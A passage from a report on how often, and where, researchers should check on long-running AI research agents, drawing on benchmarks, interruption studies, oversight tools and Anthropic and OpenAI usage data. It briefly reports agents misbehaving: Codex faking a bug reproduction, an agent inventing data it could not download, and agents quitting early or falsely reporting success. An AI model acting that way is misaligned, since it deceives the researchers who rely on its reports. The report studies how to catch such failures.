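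On the 30 research tasks, the success rate rose from 13.3% at level 1 to 66.7% at level 3. These tasks require written work, such as a research proposal, but no experiments. The benchmark also favoured tasks in which human participation was necessary or made a real difference, for example because the human knew something the agent did not. The rise shows how much an agent can gain by asking for information it lacks, but it probably overstates the benefit of participation in ordinary research.

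The benefit also depended heavily on the model. The published success and rescue rates make it possible to work out how many research tasks each model gained and lost when the simulated human joined in:

| Agent model | Solved alone | Solved in partnership | Failures rescued | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
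| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 solved six tasks alone and a different six in partnership. Each model attempted each task only once per level, so some of these changes are due to chance. On a second attempt, a model that solves a random fifth of tasks would solve about five of the 24 it had failed and probably fail most of the six it had solved. DeepSeek-V3's result is therefore close to what a second attempt without a human would produce. GPT-4.1 solved 17 tasks in partnership that it had failed alone, which is far too many to explain in this way.

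Claude Sonnet 4 submitted work on 87% of the research tasks but rarely consulted the human, who contributed only 11% of the steps. Wu and colleagues attribute its failures to finishing too early without involving the human, which is the risk of letting an agent decide when to ask.

### When extra input does harm

Moving from level 3 to level 4 raised GPT-4.1's success on the research tasks only from 20 to 21. With the volunteered message, the agent solved eight tasks it had failed at level 3 but failed seven it had solved. Coding benefited more, with 19 tasks newly solved and six newly failed.

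An AI judge attributed six of the seven broken research tasks to premature intervention, and five of the six broken coding tasks to redundant or distracting input. Both explanations are plausible for a message that arrives on a timer. But the judge never attributed a failure to an unrelated mistake by the agent, although it had that option and single attempts vary for many reasons. Running level 3 twice would have shown how many tasks change from success to failure without any new message.

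Wu and colleagues also tested what kind of input helps. On a subset of tasks from all the domains, they allowed GPT-4.1 only one form of contact at a time and measured how many of its earlier failures it recovered. When the original request left out some of the human's requirements, letting the agent ask questions recovered 29% of failures and feedback on a draft recovered 17%. In the earlier misspelling example, the need for the model to fit on a phone is a requirement of this kind. When the work needed repeated checking and correction, feedback recovered 31% and questions 14%.

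Allowing questions, feedback and approvals together recovered 21% and 24% in these two groups, less than the best single form in each. The best of three noisy results will often beat a fourth by luck, so this is weak evidence that extra contact does harm. The difference between the two groups is more useful, because a missing requirement is best dealt with before the agent commits to a solution, while people can correct errors in an output only after the agent has produced it.

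Who gives the input can matter more than how much they give. In another test, the simulated human behaved as a sceptic who demanded evidence, a busy person who wanted a quick synthesis, or an authoritative expert. Success on the research tasks differed by 33.4 percentage points (ten tasks out of 30) between the best and worst of these, although the human's share of the steps hardly changed. Real researchers may not behave like any of the three, but the result suggests that studies of check frequency also need to control for the quality of the checks.

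### A near tie and a stalled run

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller comparison. Its system, PaperClaw, divides an idea into hypotheses and fixes in advance what would count as support for each. It tests them one at a time and writes a paper once it judges it has enough evidence. A person can step in at any stage, and the system then reruns only the parts the change affects.

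The comparison is between a paper that the system completed alone and one that a person helped refine. A Claude model scored both without knowing which system had written them. According to the text, they tied at 7.0 out of 10, but the results table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. Their scores for soundness and experimental rigour were the same, and most of the difference was in clarity, where the autonomous paper scored 7.1 and the refined one 8.0. The two papers were on different topics, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of the human help.

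In another autonomous run, the agent stalled after assessing whether its experiment was feasible. Its draft had no measured results and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human steering mainly improves the weakest runs, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not report whether a person then stepped in to rescue the stalled run. If the problem was a lack of hardware, advice alone might not have fixed it.

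Even so, a script can detect a missing results file as easily as a log that has stopped changing, and the researcher can then spend time on the stalled project instead of polishing one that is going well.

### Placement and frequency

The three studies give more support for placing checks carefully than for checking often. The system produced as many acceptable papers with scripted input at three gates as with input at all 23 stages. In *HAS-BENCH*, an extra message at a fixed time gave a net gain of one research task in 30. PaperClaw's steered and autonomous papers scored about the same. None of the studies tested frequent checks by an attentive expert, so they don't show that such checks would be useless.

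The best evidence on placement comes from the three schedules with three interventions each, because comparing them holds the number of interventions constant. Comparisons with the six-point schedule do not. Five papers out of ten were acceptable when the interventions were spread between the start and the end of the project, compared with three when they were all early or all late. The gap is again only two topics, so a stronger argument for spreading interventions out is that early and late checks can fix different faults.

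The square-root formula spaces checks evenly, which doesn't suit a project with distinct stages. A bad design does most of its damage after the expensive experiments begin, and a bad result does most of its damage after the agent starts to build on it. A researcher with time for three checks could reasonably read the design before the main experiments, the raw results before any writing, and the claims before anyone relies on them. No study has tested that exact schedule. It differs from the three gates by replacing the literature check with a check of the raw results, where the cross-validation failure was easy to see.

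The placement and frequency of checks are harder to separate in longer runs. The ten topics needed only minutes of computing, and each project went through its design stage once or a few times. An agent that works for days may design a hundred experiments, and reviewing each one would mean returning to close steering. It would be more practical to check at the points that proved useful in the case reports, such as a change of task or an expensive next step, with checks at a fixed interval as a fallback.

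## What a check costs the researcher, and how to make it cheaper

A real check takes up the researcher's time, unlike the scripted advice in the *AutoResearchClaw* experiments, and reviewing the work is only part of it. The researcher has to notice that the agent needs attention, recall what the run was for, find out what has happened since they last looked, and judge whether the work is sound. They may then have to redirect the agent before going back to what they were doing. Getting back into that work can take as long after a glance as after a careful review.

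### Interruption and recovery

The best field data on returning to interrupted work come from office workers. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. The software recorded email and instant-message alerts, window switches, and when people returned to the work they had left. People stayed away for an average of nine and a half minutes after an email alert and eight minutes after an instant message. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to get back to where they had been.

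The individual times behind these averages vary widely, and a slow return may mean that the person chose to do something else useful. An email also brings new work, which an agent's log may not. Still, someone who has stopped work to read a log can easily go on to read their email. In the earlier example of an agent that costs $75 an hour and derails every eight hours, two-minute checks that catch every mistake are best made about once an hour. If the researcher also needs 16 minutes to recover from each check, the best interval is about three hours.

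One experiment found that interruptions did less harm. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, mostly German university students, answer three batches of 12 emails in the role of a personnel manager. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them roughly every two minutes with a question. Leaving out the time spent on the questions, people finished the interrupted batches in about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted one in 22.8. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and rated their stress at about 9.3 out of 20, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, but don't know whether anyone could keep this up for long.

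The two studies measured different things. The students had to deal with each question immediately and then resume their work, so they had no chance to turn to other tasks. They could also answer the emails from a simple fact sheet, whereas someone debugging a training script has far more to reconstruct. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that put developers' recovery time at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. *EditFlow* (2026) repeats a popular average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, which people often attribute to Mark but which does not appear in the 2008 experiment.

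There is little evidence that a check disrupts researchers less when the agent is working on the same project as they are, or when they choose the moment themselves. In the experiment, people lost as much time to questions related to their task as to unrelated ones. The Microsoft workers who put off answering an alert, often to finish what they were doing, took about as long to recover as those who switched at once. The workers did return sooner to windows that had stayed visible, although this may be partly because people keep their most important windows in view.

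Researchers may also underestimate how much they switch. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people were largely unaware of how long their diversions lasted. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), logs from programming software show that the rate of switching back to the editor rose over the months among developers who used AI tools and fell among those who didn't. When surveyed, about as many developers said AI had reduced their switching as said it had increased it.

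### Waits that are too long to watch and too short to use

A user who steers an agent closely avoids some of these switches but spends much of the time waiting. An agent that answers within seconds holds the user's attention, and one that works for hours frees the user for other work, but a wait of a few minutes does neither. Cognition, the company behind the coding agents Devin and Windsurf, calls this range the "Semi-Async Valley of Death".

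*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025), Cognition's announcement of two fast code-search models, estimates that the chance of losing concentration grows by 10% with each second of waiting. If that means a 10% chance every second, 41% of users would lose concentration within Cognition's five-second limit, and almost everyone would within a minute. The announcement calls the estimate rough and gives no data for it, and Cognition has a commercial interest in speed.

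For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day about what they do while waiting for an agent. Ten said they often watched it to catch errors. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but most found the agent's log illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan because a run might take "five seconds, or like an hour".

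The team then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. It lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions without disturbing the run. Sixteen people built small web tools or made short videos, once with the panel and once without it. Their typical wait was about 75 seconds. Without the panel, they left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. With it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. The panel also helped them notice gaps in their own instructions, but it increased their mental workload. Where people spent the wait is weak evidence about whether they caught more mistakes.

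Someone who steps away during a 75-second run and returns eight to ten minutes later, as the Microsoft workers did after an alert, also leaves the agent idle for most of that time. A researcher who wants to approve each experiment has a similar problem when experiments take five or ten minutes, as in autoresearch or the misspelling example. If the agent ran ten five-minute experiments in a row, the researcher would have 50 minutes for other work.

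### Reading only the result

Longer batches leave more to judge at each check, but looking only at the final output to save time can make the feedback too vague to help the agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on what its program visibly did. The agent never completed a full task. People could see that something was wrong but could not tell the agent where, because many different faults can produce the same wrong output.

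Output can also look right when the work is wrong. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a convincing video in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex appeared to reproduce a bug, with a feature working before a code change and failing after it. Luu tried the same steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

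There is less direct evidence that people who skip the process understand the work less well. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that more autonomous agents can complete tasks more correctly but may leave developers with a poorer understanding of the changes. Felder, Cena and Chen also interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing an agent's plan before it starts work. Six skimmed the plan, limited their reading time or skipped the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some did so because they expected to inspect the code later. Another barely read the finished code because they had already seen the plan, so someone with both habits would check neither the plan nor the code properly.

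In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps still missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that made the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions explicit, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly improved.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the shortcuts people take when checking an agent's work. They treat fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, assume the agent will do what its plan states, and accept code because it passes its tests. People may rely on these shortcuts more as they gain experience. Felder and colleagues cite a long-term study in which developers who saw more code from agents approved more of it and left fewer comments, though the code may also have improved.

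A record of approvals is poor evidence of oversight because it doesn't distinguish careful approvals from reflexive ones. A research team could measure how well its checks work by planting known errors in some results and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would also give the team the detection rate for the interval formula.

### Agreeing a plan first

Researchers can improve a check by doing it before the main work begins. The agent inspects the project and writes a plan, which the researcher corrects. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a guide to tasks that take days, recommends spending most of one's time on the project brief and working it out with the agent beforehand. The brief goes into a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent keeps in context throughout the run.

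The WAYPOINT system gives such plans a fixed structure. It labels each assumption by whether the agent found evidence for it in the code, took it from a named outside source, will test it later or merely asserts it. The plan also lists important decisions, the alternatives the agent rejected and the tests that will show when each phase is complete. Technical details stay hidden until the reader opens them. In the misspelling example, such a plan might have listed "customers swap letters at random" as unsupported, and the researcher could have rejected that assumption before going home.

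Felder and colleagues tested WAYPOINT with 16 people, most of them developers. Each participant planned two new features for a bookmarking application, one with WAYPOINT and the other with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. With WAYPOINT, more of the participants' requests were about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. Participants felt more in control with WAYPOINT, but the review took longer.

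Whether that extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong run costs. Ten more minutes of a $150-an-hour researcher's time cost $25, which would pay for two and a half minutes of an agent's run on a $600-an-hour cluster, or more than four hours on a $6-an-hour GPU.

A plan can fail because it is wrong or because the agent does not follow it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which good plans helped, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents often departed from their instructions. One of their interviewees saw an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out. Another received a plan that could not work because of a network restriction documented only on another team's wiki. An agent can't list an assumption it hasn't identified, so the researcher also has to ask what is missing.

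Research plans also go out of date. *You and Your Research Agent*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, points out that the most ambitious research questions don't reduce to a checklist. For exploratory work, it may be better to agree on a plan for the next few experiments and update it when the results come in.

### Steering files

A steering file makes it easier to redirect an agent that is already running. Anthropic describes a set-up in which the researcher writes new instructions in a file called STEERING.md and uploads it to the project's shared repository. A hook, a small script that runs after the agent uses a tool, periodically checks for changes and adds any new instructions to the agent's context. The researcher doesn't have to connect to the machine or wait for the agent to stop, and several colleagues can steer the same run.

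Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, built a similar channel for runs of more than 30 hours. People looked in periodically and wrote to the agent only when it was drifting from a promising course. The system held each message until the agent finished its current step, then delivered it with that step's result. The team used the guided runs to train GLM-4.5, which scored 28% higher on a benchmark of AI research tasks than a version trained on runs without human guidance. This is good evidence that the guidance improved the runs as training material, but it doesn't show how much time the message system saved.

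An agent may not follow an instruction even after receiving it. Columbia University's *Rethinking How AI Agents Work in Practice* reports that agents do not reliably interpret or follow README files, the usual written guides to a software project. Arcadia's workers likewise put their original instruction ahead of a later correction. The researcher should therefore specify which earlier instruction a correction replaces, and look for its effect in the next experiment. Corrections can also arrive late. If the agent is waiting for a six-hour command to finish, a hook that runs after each tool call won't deliver the message until the command ends.

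### Notebooks and running logs

Good records reduce the time a researcher needs to rebuild context. Goodfire gives its agents Jupyter notebooks, which keep code, results and written notes in one file. When the agents used ordinary scripts, they tended to leave near-identical files with names such as run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py, along with a clutter of images. Now each experiment has its own notebook with a date and a descriptive title. After fixing an error, the agent can also rerun one block of code without reloading a large model.

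Anthropic's guide recommends keeping a running log of the whole project that records the current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations and failed approaches, with the reason for each failure. It describes the failures as the most important part, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. If the agent also uploads its code to a shared repository as it works, people can follow its progress remotely.

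The guide's main example is a program that predicts the pattern of radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over a few days, and its results came within 1% of those from CLASS, an established program used as the reference for testing. The agent needed several restarts and made mistakes that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. The example shows that the method can work when there is a trusted answer to compare against. But it is a single project with no comparison run, so we don't know how much the log contributed.

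Both kinds of record depend on the agent's honesty and judgment. Goodfire found that its agents, which ran on 2025 models, were biased towards optimism. The agents described an F1 score of 0.5, a weak result on a common accuracy measure, as "meaningful signal", and accepted 100% accuracy without suspecting a bug. When one agent could not download a dataset, it invented data showing the trend it expected. Notebooks also keep old values in memory, so a result may depend on code that the agent has since changed or deleted. Rerunning the notebook from the top is an easy way to check for this.

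A second model can help by criticising the work during or after the run. In one case at Goodfire, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. The company still regards human validation as the main bottleneck. It says unreviewed software soon becomes too complex for people to work on, but researchers can continue with related questions while an experiment awaits review. They can therefore put off checking an isolated experiment fairly safely, but they should check it before the agent builds on the result.

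### Dashboards

A dashboard can show at a glance which run needs attention. It works best if it separates machine faults, such as a crashed job or an idle GPU, from problems in what the agent is doing, such as repeating an experiment or changing the test. Most machine faults can trigger an automatic alert, while a person usually has to interpret the agent's behaviour. If the two are mixed, the researcher has to search a long log to learn that a disk is full.

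The interface that Fu and colleagues built shows much of this information in separate panels. One panel shows the latest output from every terminal on every machine, and another shows the agent's history, searchable by keyword. Others list recent file changes and let the person switch between tasks. The design should help people work out what has happened more quickly, but the training results do not isolate its effect.

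A tidy display can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did. A display of machine faults would also have shown nothing wrong in the cross-validation run that returned only zeros. A research dashboard should therefore include a few raw results, and it could also show the agent's current goal. One way to find out that goal is to question a copy of the conversation, as Arcadia does.

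### Spending limits

A spending limit caps the damage from a problem that nobody notices. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, part of a Harvard handbook, advises giving every experiment loop a budget and a stopping condition. The sample commands in Anthropic's guide limit a job to 48 hours and a loop to 20 rounds. Because agents sometimes stop early with an excuse, the loop sends the agent back to work each time it stops, until it declares that it has finished or has completed 20 rounds.

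No controlled test shows how much spending limits save. If a researcher releases a $3,000 budget in portions of $500, a run that goes wrong can waste at most $500 before someone has to decide whether to continue. But a good run also stops when a portion runs out, perhaps at 2 a.m. To avoid this, the researcher could release enough to last the night, so that the run reaches its limit in the morning.

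Spending limits don't keep agents from giving up too soon, as two Opus 4.8 agents did when they left most of their model budget unspent. The loop also ends early when an agent mistakenly reports success, because nothing checks the report. An independent test of the result is a safer stopping condition.

### Pauses triggered by uncertainty

Ideally, an agent would ask for a check only when it needed one. SmartPause, a feature of *AutoResearchClaw*, tries to do this by estimating how uncertain the system is at each stage of a project. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system stops and asks the researcher to decide. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it and carries on alone where the researcher has nearly always agreed.

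There is little evidence for SmartPause itself. The six-point schedule could use it, but that schedule also supplied scripted expert advice. The team reported tests of the system without several of its other features, but none that removed only SmartPause. A fair test would compare SmartPause with the same number of pauses at random moments.

Its most serious weakness is that a confidently wrong agent does not pause. An agent that mistakes a bug for a breakthrough may be most confident when it most needs checking. Felder and colleagues also cite research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave ambiguities unresolved.

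Careless approvals can make this worse. One practitioner interviewed habitually pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" at an agent's requests for confirmation. SmartPause would treat such a run of approvals as a sign that the stage was safe and pause there less often, giving the researcher fewer chances to catch a later mistake. A simple safeguard is to review a random sample of the decisions the system made without pausing. If errors are as common in those as in the decisions it flagged, its uncertainty doesn't predict when it needs help.

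## What usage data show about supervision in practice

Because the agents run on their systems, Anthropic and OpenAI can see how often people step in, and both have published figures. Most of Anthropic's data come from general software work, while OpenAI has also looked closely at its own research staff. The figures show roughly how often people choose to check and how often agents finish without help, though neither company was trying to find out how often it is best to check.

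### Most turns last under a minute

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code that measured the length of each turn. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also stable.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the drop: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

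Almost all of this use therefore resembles close steering much more than an unsupervised run of an hour or more. But a turn is only a rough guide to the check interval, because some people check mid-turn by reading along while Claude works, and others type "continue" without reading. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they would probably exclude a script that restarts an agent all night, like the one at Nokia Bell Labs.

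The longest turns grew smoothly, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The first inference is reasonable, but the second is harder to draw from turn lengths, because many requests take only 45 seconds to carry out, and a longer run would not help a user who wants one function renamed. Faster models and subagents working in parallel also shorten turns, even if supervision stays the same.

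### Approving less and interrupting more

As people gain experience, they let Claude act without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions without any manual approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones.

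The two trends are compatible because a user can stop a bad action either by refusing to approve it or by interrupting it. Suppose the ninth of Claude's twelve commands is a mistake. A new user, asked to approve each command, refuses the ninth and has no need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned approvals off sees the ninth command going wrong and interrupts once. The experienced user has clicked far less but may have followed the work just as closely.

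Anthropic may be right that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but the interruption rate is measured per turn, and longer turns leave more time for something to go wrong. If experienced users' turns were about 1.8 times as long as beginners', the same rate of interruptions per minute would explain the whole rise in interruptions per turn. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that some of the shift in approvals may simply reflect people changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

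Step-by-step supervision is also less common on harder work. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Approving every action becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so complex tasks get less approval per step even though they leave more room for error.

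### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their causes. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
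| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
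| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 37% of the interruptions clearly supplied information, corrected the work or changed the goal. Another 14% came from people who wanted to take over or no longer needed Claude, so counting every interruption as an error would overstate how often the agent went wrong.

The left-hand columns are useful for planning an overnight run, when a question can leave the agent idle until morning. A researcher could prevent many stops by granting access beforehand and making sure the agent can run its own tests. Choices between approaches are harder to anticipate, but the brief could say which ones the agent may make alone. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so the figures don't show how many stops were worthwhile.

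### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people can step in less often without getting worse results. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, and the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions, so staff may have intervened less on easy work and just as often on hard work. Interventions per session would also fall if sessions became shorter.

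A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions after each prompt. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

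Users who knew more about the subject let Claude do more at a time and got better results. An expert's prompt led to 12 actions and a novice's to five. The study counts a success as verified only if there is hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Users at the intermediate level or above achieved verified success in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts achieved verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

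The usage data suggest that knowledgeable users can leave an agent longer between checks, perhaps because clear instructions prevent some mistakes and experience helps in recovering from others. But a model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Some users may therefore have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

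Claude also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Many users are probably skimming, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how thoroughly people check.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for laboratories to track, including how much of the research AI performs and how well people oversee their agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. People are therefore handing over much more work at once, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how often they check on it, which could be every ten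 minutes or once a day.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's figures cover work closer to this report's subject, although its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and how long each task would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

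Those hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a human. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent might finish such a task in 40 minutes or run all night. The finding therefore doesn't show how often people intervened per hour of agent work. "At least one" also covers everything from a single remark to constant steering.

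OpenAI published a second report in November, this time with estimates of the unaided success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time for the task | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

When agents complete 35% of tasks unaided, some of the other 65% may still succeed with a person's help. For example, if agents completed 35 out of 100 tasks alone and another 40 after a person stepped in, 75 would succeed, and just over half of those successes would involve an intervention, much as in the September report. The numbers in this example are invented, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the real overall success rate may be very different.

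The table also allows a rough test of the constant-rate model, in which doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Under this model, the March success rate of 23% would fall to about 5% on tasks twice as long, and the October rate of 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 13% and 35%. Agents may become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as Ord now argues, or researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed. The tasks weren't assigned at random, so the logs aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

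### Different intervals within one laboratory

Unaided success varied even more by type of work. EconoTimes reports that, between 1 August and 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of these coding tasks, which overlooks any they finished with help.

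The interval formula shows roughly how much this difference matters. Suppose both kinds of task take an agent four hours at $75 an hour, and a check again costs $37.50. If derailments happen at a constant rate and account for every task that agents did not complete alone, the rate is about 0.06 per hour for monitoring and 0.35 for serving code. The best interval is then about four hours for monitoring and an hour and a half for serving code, so the researcher would leave the monitoring agent alone until the end but check the serving code twice along the way.

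These intervals are only illustrative, since real tasks differ in length and some interventions are unnecessary. Checking both agents every two and a half hours would raise the losses by only a little over a tenth. A researcher with plenty of time could reasonably use one interval for both, but a busy one should use most of the checks on the serving code.

The consequences of a mistake may matter more than this difference in success rates. Tests can catch much faulty serving code before anyone relies on it, but a monitoring agent that misses a problem may waste hours of computing on a large cluster. A high success rate can also be misleading for monitoring. If only one task in ten contains a real problem, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time. A researcher should know what share of real problems a monitoring agent catches before leaving it alone.

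### Longer requests and more agents at once

People outside the laboratories are also asking agents to do longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people used OpenAI's coding agent Codex during the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

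That is less dramatic than it sounds, because if long requests are rare, someone who sends ten times as many requests is almost ten times as likely to make at least one long request, even if the typical request hasn't changed. Requests for a day's work also don't always succeed, as the rates for OpenAI's own researchers show.

The number of agents running at once is better evidence about supervision. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working at the same time at some point each week. A person can read only one agent's log at a time, so when three agents run together, each works unwatched for at least two-thirds of that time on average.

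OpenAI's researchers go much further. The Rundown AI reports that their agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. More than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. A researcher who spent two hours a day on 15-minute checks would make eight checks, or one for every 5.7 hours of agent work. Some of that running time may belong to subagents, and one check could cover several of them. Still, even researchers who distrusted their agents would not have time to steer most of this work closely.

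More running time does not necessarily produce more good research. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", which fits the problems found in logs of unattended runs. Johnston and colleagues also caution that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Its staff can use the agents without limits and know the models unusually well.

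### Weaknesses in the data

Most of the success rates come from a model classifying transcripts, so they depend heavily on how success is defined. In the Anthropic follow-up, users at the intermediate level or above had a verified success in about 30% of sessions and at least a partial success in more than 90%. The unaided rates at OpenAI must also depend on its classifier's threshold. Many silent experimental errors also don't appear in transcripts.

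OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks with no clear outcome. Suppose the classifier can't judge 20 tasks in 100, and agents complete half of the other 80 alone. The true unaided success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omission probably matters most for exploratory research, where a result may be interesting without being clearly right or wrong. The published rates may therefore describe well-defined engineering better than the work researchers most need advice on.

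The mix of tasks has also changed, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its September report shows a notable rise since January in the use of agents to monitor runs, the task they do best. If agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all others, raising monitoring from 10% to 40% of the work would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved. This example doesn't show that the change in tasks caused the actual rise from 23% to 46%. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder tasks, which would hide some of their improvement.

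The biggest difficulty in using these data to choose a check interval is that an intervention may have been unnecessary. A researcher who comments on every first draft will lower the unaided success rate even if the agent would have succeeded without the comments. A session with no interventions may have gone smoothly, or nobody may have checked it.

In the Anthropic follow-up, a user's objections to the output count as evidence of failure, so a session may look more successful than it was if the user never read the output. Hard evidence such as passing tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic found that interventions fell and success rose among its own staff. Less careful reading could explain part of both trends, although nothing in the figures shows that it does.

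Both companies also sell agents and earn more when people use them for longer, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that users give agents too little autonomy. There is less reason to doubt the less flattering results, such as the 25% rate for serving code or the finding that most successful long tasks needed at least one intervention.

Outside evidence is limited. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions from open-source developers, in which users often had to correct the agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's usage records with GitHub productivity data, so it does not have to rely only on a model's reading of the transcript. Even an evaluator with access to a laboratory can't always publish what it finds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment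 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

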